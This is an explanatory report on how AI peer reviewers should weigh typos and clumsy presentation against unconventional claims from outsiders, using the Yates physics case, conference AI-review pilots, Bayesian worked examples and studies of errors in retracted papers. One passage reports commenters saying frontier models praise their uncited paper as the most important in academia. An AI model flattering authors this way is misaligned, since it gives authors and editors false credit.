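# Should AI reviewers discount unconventional claims for superficial errors?

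## What an AI reviewer is asked to judge, and the two ways it can fail

An AI reviewer is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude), alone or with tools such as web search, that reads a piece of research and reports its faults, a score or a recommendation. Conferences and journals have begun to use them alongside human referees, and people outside universities use ordinary chatbots for the same job. Some papers come from outsiders, meaning authors without the training, affiliation or publication record usual in the field. Some papers make an unconventional claim, one that most specialists would at first think unlikely. Such a paper may also contain misspellings, odd formatting or clumsy English, and whoever builds or uses an AI reviewer has to decide how much those flaws should count against the claim.

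### The Yates case

People disagreed in 2026 about what to judge in a physics paper by Brandon Yates, a composer for the animated series *Death Battle*. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* reports that Yates has no formal training in physics. After watching online lectures by the Canadian physicist Eric Poisson, he wrote a computer algebra program to explore junction conditions, the rules in general relativity for joining two spacetimes across a thin shell. By March he had a result he thought might be new, and he submitted it to the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics*. He told Retraction Watch that the referees asked only for presentational fixes, such as using his keywords more often. In the article's comments, someone writing as Yates added that they had also requested numerical examples and checks of specific limits. The journal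 published the paper on June 20 and listed him as an independent researcher.

The next day a physicist, who declined to give Retraction Watch a full name, emailed the journal. The physicist wrote that Yates "appears to have no formal education in any STEM-related field" and that this, together with how technical the work was, strongly suggested that AI had generated the manuscript. In the passages that Retraction Watch quotes, the physicist does not identify a faulty equation. Yates answered that he had used AI for academic phrasing, typesetting and help with a script that verifies the algebra, and that the mathematics did not depend on it. The journal investigated, then dropped the matter. Its co-executive editor, Francesco Bajardi, said the journal had found no evidence of improper AI use but could not be certain, and called Yates's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious".

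The email was mostly a judgement of Yates, but Poisson judged the physics. He told a journalist that he saw no sign of major AI involvement, described the paper as a straightforward exercise "with no particular interest nor novelty", and found nothing objectionable in it. These remarks are not equivalent to a line-by-line check.

A reviewer, human or machine, can react to at least four things here, and they come apart easily:

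- **The author.** The complaint started from Yates's education, and Bajardi's suspicion from his missing affiliation.
- **The presentation.** This covers wording, layout, typesetting and keywords. The referees wanted some of it changed. The anonymous physicist found the paper too technical for its author, so a professional appearance did Yates no good either.
- **The plausibility of the claim**, before anyone checks it. According to the commenter writing as Yates, the shell in his solutions carries surface stress but exactly zero surface energy density, which violates a standard requirement for ordinary matter. A reader could balk at that without opening the derivation.
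- **The argument and its evidence.** Here that means the derivation, the limits the referees wanted checked and the verification script.

Only the last of these settles whether the result holds, and the other three are at best indirect signs. Yates's case is also fairly easy, because an expert who looked at the content found it routine. If the same composer had claimed that general relativity fails near black holes, Poisson could hardly have answered in two sentences.

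### Peer review and the machines now inside it

In ordinary peer review, an author sends a manuscript to a journal or conference. An editor rejects plainly unsuitable submissions (a "desk rejection") and sends the rest to a few specialists, who report on whether the work is new, sound, important and clear. The editor then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or asks for revisions. Large conferences run a stricter timetable. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) describes two phases of review for its 2027 meeting, with authors and reviewers anonymous to each other throughout. A paper with bad enough first reviews is rejected without a chance for its authors to reply. The others go to additional reviewers, their authors answer questions and point out factual mistakes, and the committee discusses each paper before the final decision. *Can AI Help Fix Peer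 Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this reviewing, nearly always unpaid.

This process produces noisy verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2014 and 2021. The organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% and 50.6%). Agreement with human decisions is therefore a poor test of whether an AI reviewer has judged a paper correctly.

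The largest official use of AI reviewers so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that all 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside their human ones. The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could test the mathematics with Python code and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The system was designed to comment on presentation, but its reviews carried no score or recommendation, so readers decided how much weight to give those comments. In a survey afterwards, respondents rated the AI reviews as more prone than human ones to overemphasise minor issues.

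AAAI is continuing the pilot for 2027. The AI reviews again contain no ratings, the assigned reviewers see them only after submitting their own, and humans make every decision. A model will also summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. Kim and colleagues mention a second deployment, the "Fast Track" process at the medical journal *NEJM AI*. CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, has been more cautious. For 2027 it planned tools that check whether submissions are complete, match papers to reviewers and support desk rejections, but no AI system decides on acceptance. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise a concern similar to this report's, that such tools could disadvantage "less conventionally structured work".

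Unofficial use is also common. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that the detection company Pangram examined 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. A detector's estimate may be wrong, but some reviewers also admit to using AI against the rules. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers also found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers had used a model after explicitly agreeing not to, and rejected 497 submissions as a penalty.

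Other venues put the responsibility on the reviewer. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a quantum information conference, allows AI help if reviewers evaluate the submission themselves, verify any AI analysis they rely on and disclose that they used AI. PREreview, a site where people post public reviews of preprints (papers not yet through peer review), expects people to author all reviews. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) nonetheless describes some reviews that look AI-written but don't declare it, and some reviewers who properly declare their AI use and publish several reviews in quick succession. An author who gets a review presented as human-written in 2026 may well be reading a model's assessment of the manuscript.

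Quality alone may not limit the use of AI reviewers for much longer. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

### Three kinds of error and two kinds of failure

"The paper contains errors" can mean very different things. In an invented example, an outsider reports a trial in which a common food additive halves the time it takes to recover from a fever.

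A *superficial error* is one that can be corrected without changing the argument or the evidence. For example, an author might misspell "placebo" as "placbo", or refer the reader to Figure 3 when the graph is in Figure 2.

A *local error* is one whose correction changes a step or number but not the main claim. For example, the author reports the average age of the treated patients as 41 when the data give 44. Correcting the table does not affect the claim that the additive halves recovery time.

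An error is *decisive* if correcting it removes or substantially changes the main claim. For example, a paper might claim that patients recovered faster on a drug than on placebo, but its analysis code swapped the labels of the two groups. With the labels corrected, the placebo patients recovered faster.

The definitions depend on what happens after the correction, whatever the size of the error. Swapped labels, for example, may involve only two words. The definitions also differ from the categories that reviewers commonly use. Kim and colleagues had scientists grade each criticism in a review by its significance, with typos and matters of style in a middle grade, "Marginally Significant". That is a sensible way to grade advice to an author, who wants to know about typos, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

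A reviewer can misjudge the claim itself in two ways. *False dismissal* is rejecting or ignoring a claim that is right. The journal would have made this error if it had withdrawn Yates's paper over his missing degree and the calculation was sound. *False credit* is accepting or praising a claim that is wrong, as the referees would have done if they had passed a broken derivation because it looked like every other paper in the journal.

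Crediting a wrong claim is easier to notice than dismissing a correct one, because readers can find and publicly correct a mistake once it is in print. If nobody reads a correct claim past the first page, nobody corrects the dismissal, and the author may give up. The two failures also trade off against each other. A reviewer can avoid giving outsiders false credit by rejecting them all, or avoid dismissing anyone by praising everyone, so a low rate of one failure means little without the rate of the other.

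An AI reviewer can also flatter an author with undeserved credit. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article claimed that "every frontier model" ranks their paper as the most important and truthful in all of academia, and added that it was still uncited. We can't tell from the comment whether the paper is right, but the models' praise is weak evidence that it is.

### More papers, and better-looking ones

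Both failures matter more now because reviewers have less time per paper. Biswas and colleagues report that submissions to the AAAI conference rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in a year. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 submissions every 60 days or so and now receives that many every 19 days. The post also describes a "review death spiral" in which noisier reviewing gives sloppy papers a better chance of acceptance, so researchers submit more of them, which makes reviewing noisier still.

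The pressure is plainest at arXiv, the online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them. Its volunteer moderators do not peer-review submissions, but they screen them for careful preparation and professional language as well as content. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators stepped in only when someone went well above it. That limit is now in doubt. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice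 and improves its moderation tools.

The complaint is about quality as well as volume. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv on "thin papers of narrow scope", authors who split one study into several articles, and a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks.

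Measures like these are harder on outsiders. The cap applies to the person who submits, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit, which someone working alone can't do. Rejected submissions count toward the total, as Avasthi (2026) notes in a post attacking the policy, so a false dismissal also uses up one of the author's two places for the month. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough. This rule screens authors before anyone reads their argument. In March, Yates was looking on X for such an endorsement for a different paper.

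ArXiv may also suspend authors for a year if they leave unchecked model output in a paper, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's note to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". An invented reference in a background paragraph might be a superficial error by the definition above, since deleting it could leave the argument untouched, but arXiv still punishes it as a sign that nobody checked the text. Human referees miss such references. Cox and colleagues cite cases in which the detection company GPTZero found apparently non-existent references in conference papers that had passed peer review.

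Meanwhile, ordinary surface flaws have become easy to fix. A language model can turn rough notes into fluent academic English and typeset the equations, whether or not the equations are right. Wrong papers can now look as professional as good ones, which makes false credit more likely. False dismissal is also more likely, because an author who writes without such help, perhaps in a second language, looks worse by comparison than the same author would have in 2020.

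Suppose an AI reviewer is given a paper by an unknown author. The paper makes a claim most specialists would doubt, and it contains a misspelt theorem, two mislabelled figures and some awkward English. The reviewer could treat these errors as evidence that the claim is wrong, treat them as a reason to give another paper its full attention first, or list them for correction and judge the argument as if they weren't there. Which should it do?

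## How much a superficial error says about the claim

Typos are evidence against a claim only if wrong papers contain them more often than right papers do. How much they should lower a reviewer's confidence depends on how much more often wrong papers contain them, and on how likely the claim was before the reviewer noticed the typos.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The *base rate* is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be right. A reviewer can use it as the probability that a particular claim is right before knowing anything else about it. If one claim in 1,000 is right, 999 are wrong, so the *odds* of being right are 1 to 999. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns the odds back into a probability, which here is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%.

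A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a sign, such as a typo, bears on the claim. It is the share of right claims that show the sign, divided by the share of wrong claims that show it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

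In an illustrative example, one in 1,000 of the unconventional claims an AI reviewer receives is right, and careless presentation appears in 60% of the wrong papers and 20% of the right ones. Careless presentation then has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, so it divides the odds that a paper is right by 3. The chance that a careless-looking paper is right falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

The reviewer can also check the central step of the argument, perhaps by rederiving the key equation or rerunning the main analysis. Suppose 95% of right claims pass this check and 2% of wrong ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 95/2, or 47.5. A failure divides them by 98/5, or about 20, so it is much stronger evidence against the claim than apparent carelessness is.

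| Evidence so far | Chance of being right, ignoring presentation | Chance of being right, with the penalty for careless presentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check yet | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| One pass | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Two independent passes | 69% | 43% |
| Three independent passes | 99.1% | 97.3% |

A claim can pass such a good check and still probably be wrong. Among 100,000 claims, 100 are right, and 95 of those pass. The other 99,900 are wrong, and 2% of them, or 1,998, also pass. So only 95 of the 2,093 claims that pass, or 4.5%, are right.

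### When the penalty matters

Careless presentation always divides the odds by 3 in this example, but the effect on the probability depends on what else the reviewer knows. Before any check, the penalty lowers the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After the claim has passed two checks, the penalty is enough to change the assessment from "probably right" to "probably wrong". After three, it again makes little difference. If a check never let a wrong claim through, passing it would show that the claim was right, however many typos the paper had. Computer verification of a complete proof comes close to such a check, provided the formal statement matches what the author claims.

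So the penalty matters most to a reviewer who has done some checking but not enough. Such a reviewer would do better to check again, since a third pass raises the careless paper from 43% to 97%.

The table probably overstates the penalty too, because it treats presentation and the check as independent. Suppose careless authors are wrong more often because they make algebra mistakes. Once the reviewer has verified the algebra, carelessness is no longer a reason to doubt it, though it could still be a reason to doubt things the reviewer hasn't verified, such as whether the author recorded the measurements properly.

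The passes also have to be independent, and two AI reviewers may share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so adding a second system helps. But every system missed the other seven, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

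Suppose half of the wrong claims that survive the first check have a flaw of that sort, which a second check can't detect either. Passing the second check then multiplies the odds by 1.9 instead of 47.5, and the 69% in the table becomes 8%. Wrongly treating two similar checks as independent therefore distorts the answer far more than ignoring the typos does.

### Counting one thing twice

Suppose the reviewer learns that the author is an outsider, and that outsider status would, on its own, also divide the odds by 3. Dividing by 3 twice, for a total of 9, would be correct only if outsiders wrote no more clumsily than specialists whose claims were equally right or wrong. They probably do write more clumsily, because specialists learn their field's style in training and many outsiders have no colleague to proofread for them.

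The reviewer should therefore ask how much further clumsy writing lowers the odds that a paper is right, once it knows the author is an outsider. If 80% of outsiders' wrong papers and 70% of their right papers look clumsy, clumsiness divides those odds by only 80/70, or 1.14. Outsider status and clumsiness together divide them by 3.4. After two passes of the central check, the paper has a 40% chance of being right, compared with 20% under the double penalty.

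A reviewer can also double-count evidence when using a base rate. If "one in 1,000" comes from counting outsiders' claims, it already accounts for outsider status, and the reviewer shouldn't lower the estimate again for that reason.

Data on replication show how much such signs can overlap. In *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024) collected 299 attempts to repeat published studies in psychology and behavioural economics, of which 42% succeeded, and trained models to predict which ones. Each model's score is how often it would rank a study that replicated above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A model given background facts, including the topic, sample size, reported statistics and authors' seniority, scored 0.70, as did a model given only the wording. A model given both scored about 0.72. Two unrelated signs of that strength should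 reach roughly 0.77 together, on the usual assumption of bell-shaped scores. The small sample may have held the combined model back, but much of what the wording revealed seems to have been in the background facts already.

*Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* analysed an earlier text-based model and found that its predictions tracked features such as the number of named entities in a paper. It concluded that the model was learning language style, which may differ between subfields. Style also depends on where an author learned English. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found a sharp change in scientific wording in 2024, stronger among scholars in non-native English contexts. A reviewer that marks a paper down for unusual English may only be penalizing the author's background.

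### When anyone can buy polish

Tidiness is also evidence. In the example, 80% of right papers and 40% of wrong ones look tidy, so tidiness doubles the odds that a paper is right. Suppose half of the careless authors, right and wrong alike, run their drafts through a chatbot. Then 90% of right papers and 70% of wrong ones look tidy, and tidiness multiplies the odds by only 1.3. If all careless authors do this, right and wrong papers look equally tidy, so tidiness is no longer evidence.

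The penalty for papers that still look careless depends on whether right and wrong papers are polished equally often. If authors use chatbots at the same rate for both, the penalty stays at 3 and applies to fewer papers. But wrong papers may get more polish, for instance because a chatbot wrote most of the text. If careless presentation appeared in 10% of wrong papers and 15% of right ones, a typo would make the claim more likely to be right.

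Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a similar reversal for a related feature of prose, its complexity. They took the preprints posted since 2023 from a collection of 2.1 million, estimated which abstracts a language model had helped to write, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue if they were written without such help, but less likely if they were written with it. Referees' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

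Judging research by its prose seems to have gone from mildly useful to misleading within two years of ChatGPT's release. The data end in June 2024, however, and they use publication and writing complexity as imperfect proxies for truth and polish. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will turn to pedigree and affiliation instead. That would be worse for outsiders than the old penalty for poor prose, since they can fix their spelling but not their affiliation.

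Treating AI polish as a bad sign would be the opposite mistake. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that such writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. A statistic in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) seems to point the other way. At least one of 12 terms associated with language models appeared in 15.8% of retracted papers from 2024, compared with 8.1% of published ones. But retractions are rare. Of the roughly 246,000 papers from that year with such a term, journals had retracted 262, or about 1 in 940. The paper treats the difference only as a source of hypotheses.

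### Do small errors predict large ones?

The best argument for discounting a sloppy paper is that small and large errors have a common cause. An author who rushed the references probably rushed the statistics too. A reviewer can notice typos and careless references while reading, whereas auditing the raw data takes days, if the data are available at all. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024) offer some support for a common cause in *Opening the black box of article retractions*. They surveyed 97 researchers about data-handling errors that had led to retractions, and inattention was the most frequent cause.

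Researchers who study spelling make the same argument. *Spelling errors in health and medical abstracts*, a preprint, calls such errors a sign of rushed practice and hence a "potential indicator of poor research quality". Median Watch's *Casual inference and pubic health* (both misspellings are deliberate) reports that a set of fifteen common errors rose from 0.1 per 10,000 abstracts in 1970 to 8.7 in 2023, and blames researchers for putting quantity before quality. But the post also says that a spelling error "does not undermine the content of a paper". The rising error rate may well show that scientists are more rushed, but it doesn't show that papers with spelling errors are more likely to be wrong.

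Psychologists have studied errors in reported statistics, which bear more directly on a paper's claims. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below .05. Readers can recompute it from other numbers in the paper. In *Willingness to Share Research Data*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) recomputed the p-values for 1,148 significant results in 49 papers from two leading journals. They found 49 that didn't match, and 47 of the printed values were too small, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

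Wicherts and colleagues also knew which authors had shared their data when asked. The 28 papers whose authors hadn't shared data contained about half of the results but 36 of the 49 errors. Their evidence was also weaker, with 16.7% of their p-values between .03 and .05, compared with 9.1% in the other papers. Seven papers reported a nonsignificant result as significant, and none of their authors had shared data. The common-cause argument predicts this pattern, in which visible slips go with weak evidence and a reluctance to share data.

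The link between sharing data and making fewer errors didn't hold up well. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original result from the original data, then repeated the study on 286 papers from four other journals, using statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values. Papers with shared data had 56% fewer errors in the original study but only 17% fewer in the repeat, a difference that could easily be chance. In the repeat, results wrongly reported as significant appeared in 14 of 178 papers without shared data (8%) and 7 of 108 papers with it (6%). They also tried 96 reasonable ways of analysing the number of errors, and only seven gave a significant link. They cite three other large studies, by Nuijten and colleagues, that found no convincing link either.

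One result in their regression does support the discount. Papers whose significant p-values were closer to .05 had more reporting errors, a pattern too strong to put down to chance, though the original sample hadn't clearly shown it. The pattern may be partly mechanical, because authors often report tiny p-values as "p < .001", which is hard to get wrong.

The strongest evidence for the discount comes from medicine. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) paired each of 50 retracted trial reports with an unretracted one from the same journal. Three scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted searched all 100 for contradictions within each report, such as three subgroups of 5, 5 and 6 patients in a trial of 15. They found at least one contradiction in 84% of the retracted reports and 48%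 of the others.

That is a real difference, but only a factor of 1.75. If we use 1.75 instead of 3 in the worked example, the careless paper has a 56% chance of being right after two passes, instead of 43%. Retraction is also a poor measure of whether a result is wrong. Journals had withdrawn 12 of the 50 reports for plagiarism or duplication, and a plagiarised result can be true. Cole and colleagues advise against using a set number of discrepancies as grounds for discounting a trial, and would ask its authors for the raw data instead.

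Cole and colleagues' own paper illustrates why. According to Times Higher Education, an academic found three mistakes in it, in rounding, labelling and a graph, almost as soon as it appeared. Three discrepancies was one of the cut-offs the team had tried for spotting retracted trials.

Writing style separates bad papers from good ones even less well. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 matched controls on five measures of obscure writing, such as jargon and abstraction. Together, the measures classified 60.7% of papers correctly, where chance would give 50%. The fraudulent papers were easier to read on the standard readability score. Herzenstein and colleagues similarly found that studies that failed to replicate tended to be vague but upbeat and authoritative in tone. A reviewer who rewards smooth, confident prose could therefore favor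 papers that are fraudulent or don't replicate.

| Sign | Retracted papers with it | Comparison papers with it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any contradiction in a trial report (Cole and colleagues) | 84% | 48% | 1.75 |
| Three or more contradictions (Cole and colleagues) | 70% | 34% | 2.1 |
| Flagged by five measures of obscure writing (Markowitz) | 67% | 46% | 1.5 |

None of these reaches the factor of 3 assumed in the worked example. The signs that come closest are contradictions in the numbers, which a reviewer should investigate anyway.

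The mere presence of an error is almost no evidence against a paper's claim, because nearly every accepted paper has one. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker over 2,500 published machine learning papers. It ignored spelling and grammar and looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and references to the wrong figure. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, and people who examined a sample of the flags confirmed 83% of them. The checker flagged potentially substantive mistakes much less often, in 24% to 36% of papers depending on the venue, so the kind of error is more informative than the presence of one.

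None of these studies tests whether papers with more spelling or grammar errors are more likely to have false main claims. All of them use published papers, which referees and often copy-editors had already cleaned up, and most of the papers come from psychology, medicine or machine learning. None samples unconventional claims by unknown authors. A useful study would count the typos in such authors' preprints before anyone edits them, have experts check the central arguments without seeing the typos, and test whether preprints with more typos have weaker arguments. Until someone does that, a reviewer who applies a large penalty for misspellings is guessing how large it should be.

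### Persuasive arguments and checkable ones

A reviewer might trust a paper too little because of typos, or too much because of a brilliant presentation. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth when he read other fringe historians, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. At least some of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that in ancient history he couldn't tell a true argument from a false one by how convincing it felt.

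For Alexander, an argument's persuasiveness had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the correct response was to ignore it and stay with the base rate, which in practice meant believing the professors of archaeology. He limits this rule in the later Slate Star Codex repost, saying that he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never learn to ignore persuasive arguments, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

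One reader of the 2013 essay, celandine13, objected that strange claims are often not that hard to judge, since a non-biologist can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000 and can often "go in and check the math". When another reader proposed testing arguments against reality, Alexander replied that people can usually choose which studies to believe and how to interpret them. He agreed that questions anyone can easily test, such as simple physics questions, are the least vulnerable to cranks.

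Both sides have a point, and which one applies to an AI reviewer depends on how it checks the paper. If it reads a fluent derivation and reports that the steps seem to follow, it may approve 90% of right arguments and 90% of wrong ones. Its approval is then no evidence that the argument is right, however carefully it words the report. If it recomputes the key integral and passes 95% of right arguments but only 2% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that the argument is right by 47.5. The same model could do either. To find out which, someone has to give it arguments from the relevant field that are known to be wrong and count how many it passes.

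A reviewer that can't check a claim should keep its probability at the base rate for similar claims and report that it hasn't checked. The reviewer still won't believe an unconventional claim, but the author will know that the argument is untested and wasn't rejected for its spelling.

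## Deciding which outsider claims deserve a full check

Nobody can fully check every unusual claim, so reviewers have to *triage*, deciding beforehand which claims get a full check. Mathematicians and physicists have done this with their own mail for decades. Much of that mail concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book about the question, reports in *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he usually receives about one attempted proof a month. Seven had come in the previous two weeks, and one author had sent 41 follow-up emails. Scott Aaronson, another theoretical computer scientist, writes in *Cracking the Top Fifty!* that he gets at least six or seven emails a day confidently solving P versus NP, quantum gravity or some other great problem. Many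 now include transcripts in which ChatGPT fills in the details.

### Declining to check is not a verdict

In January 2008, several people asked Aaronson about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He answered that reading all such papers would leave him no time for anything else, and that this one somehow didn't seem plausible enough. László Babai, an expert on the problem, set everything else aside and studied it. A commenter on Aaronson's post credits Babai with finding the flaw, and the preprint's author retracted the claim.

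Aaronson's hunch was correct, but only someone who had studied the paper could say that the algorithm failed. If an AI reviewer skips a paper because the claim looks unlikely and reports "not convincing", an editor may count that as evidence against the paper. A second reviewer who sees the report may do the same, and the paper then has two negative reviews although nobody has examined the argument. If the first reviewer instead writes "I did not check the derivation", the editor can send the paper to someone else. A reviewer who has checked it can write "equation 4 does not follow from equation 3", and the author can answer that objection.

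A decision not to check a claim can easily turn into a judgment that the claim is wrong. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible*, a 2011 post on the mathematics blog experimentalmath.info, puts the chance that a big proof from an unlikely source holds up at 5% at best. If the paper also shows warning signs, the post advises readers to assume that the result is wrong until someone proves it right. That is reasonable advice for deciding whether to spend time on a paper, but a referee who called the result wrong on that basis would be reporting a conclusion that nobody had checked.

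Unlike Aaronson, an AI reviewer usually has the whole paper in front of it before it decides anything, and reading takes it very little effort. It has to ration the more demanding work, such as rederiving equations, rerunning an analysis or searching the literature. Because a reviewer can read a paper without checking anything, its report should list which of these it did.

### Three screening lists

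Baez published the oldest of the well-known lists, *The Crackpot Index*, in 1998. It scores "potentially revolutionary contributions to physics", starting from −5. A logically inconsistent statement adds 3 points, each mention of "Einstien" adds 5, and comparing oneself to Galileo adds 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions. Caldwell adapted the list for a prime number mailing list in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, and calls his version partly a joke with serious signs in it. Baez's original is probably best read the same way. It would be strange as a real scoring rule, since misspelling Einstein adds more points than contradicting oneself, and ten misspellings add as many as having no testable predictions.

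The physicist Sean Carroll wrote *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (2007) for his blog, Preposterous Universe. He demands that people with unorthodox theories learn the field, confront the fundamental objections to their claims, and present those claims completely and unambiguously.

Carroll's list inspired Aaronson to ask, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, how a reader can decide "in ten minutes or less" whether a solution to a famous problem is worth reading. Aaronson admits that an author's identity plays some role in such decisions, but he leaves it out because of the danger of elitism and considers only what a reader can infer from the text.

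Sorted by what a reviewer would have to look at, the main items fall into three groups:

| What the item concerns | Baez | Carroll | Aaronson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation | Words in capitals; misspelt names of physicists | Clear expression | No TeX; too much space on standard material |
| The author | Comparisons with Einstein or Galileo; hopes of a Nobel Prize; complaints of conspiracy | Basic competence in the field | (left out on purpose) |
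| Content | Contradicting a real experiment; undefined terms; no testable predictions | Answers to the fundamental objections; a theory that anyone can use to make predictions | Conflict with an impossibility result; proving too much; a "proof" that ends as a plausibility argument |

Baez gives most of his high scores to items about a theory's author. These items may well identify people who are unpleasant to correspond with, but someone with a persecution complex can still write a correct equation. Some of the signs that experimentalmath.info added to Aaronson's list also depend on the author's circumstances. One is that the paper thanks no genuine expert for comments on a draft, which we would expect from an author who doesn't know any.

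### Which signs still work

Mathematicians typeset their papers in TeX or its common variant, LaTeX. Aaronson estimated in 2008 that checking for TeX alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthrough claims. The only exceptions he named were David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two quantum computing pioneers who wrote breakthrough papers without it. A commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. The test worked because TeX took some effort to learn, and people trained in mathematics had usually learned it. Now that a chatbot can do the typesetting, clean LaTeX is almost no evidence of training. Its absence may still be evidence of something, but mostly that the author didn't use a chatbot for the typesetting.

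Singh (2025), writing about arXiv, reaches the same conclusion about presentation generally. Aaronson's ninth sign, grand talk of practical consequences and deep implications, has become harder to interpret too. Among preprints written without a language model, Kusumegi and colleagues found that promotional language went with a higher chance of publication, while among those written with one it went with a lower chance. (Aaronson aimed the sign at claims about famous problems, and he notes that most papers make the opposite mistake and never explain why anyone should read them.)

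Invented references and leftover chatbot remarks are newer surface signs, and they are more informative than a typo. arXiv penalizes them, but The Next Web points out that such a rule catches only the most careless authors. It doesn't catch fluent papers whose claims are wrong.

Tests of content have stayed more reliable, because rewording a wrong argument doesn't make it right. One of the most useful is to check whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. The problem 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Most specialists believe that no fast algorithm solves it. 2SAT is the same problem with two variables per condition, and computers solve it quickly. Suppose a paper argues that 3SAT must be slow because there are exponentially many choices and a computer has to rule out each one.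 The same argument would show that 2SAT is slow, which is false, so the argument must be wrong. Fortnow lists papers with this fault first among the three kinds of P versus NP paper he receives.

One commenter on Aaronson's post recalled pointing this out to an author, who replied that the key lemma didn't hold for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reply assumes the answer, since the question was which step of the proof fails when "three" becomes "two". An AI reviewer can run this test by making the substitution and checking each step of the proof. If every step still holds, the reviewer has refuted the proof. The preprint on graph isomorphism had a related weakness. According to an argument that Aaronson links to, its approach would also have shown that P equals NP, which most specialists think is false. That would be a strong reason to doubt the preprint, but it wouldn't refute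 it, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

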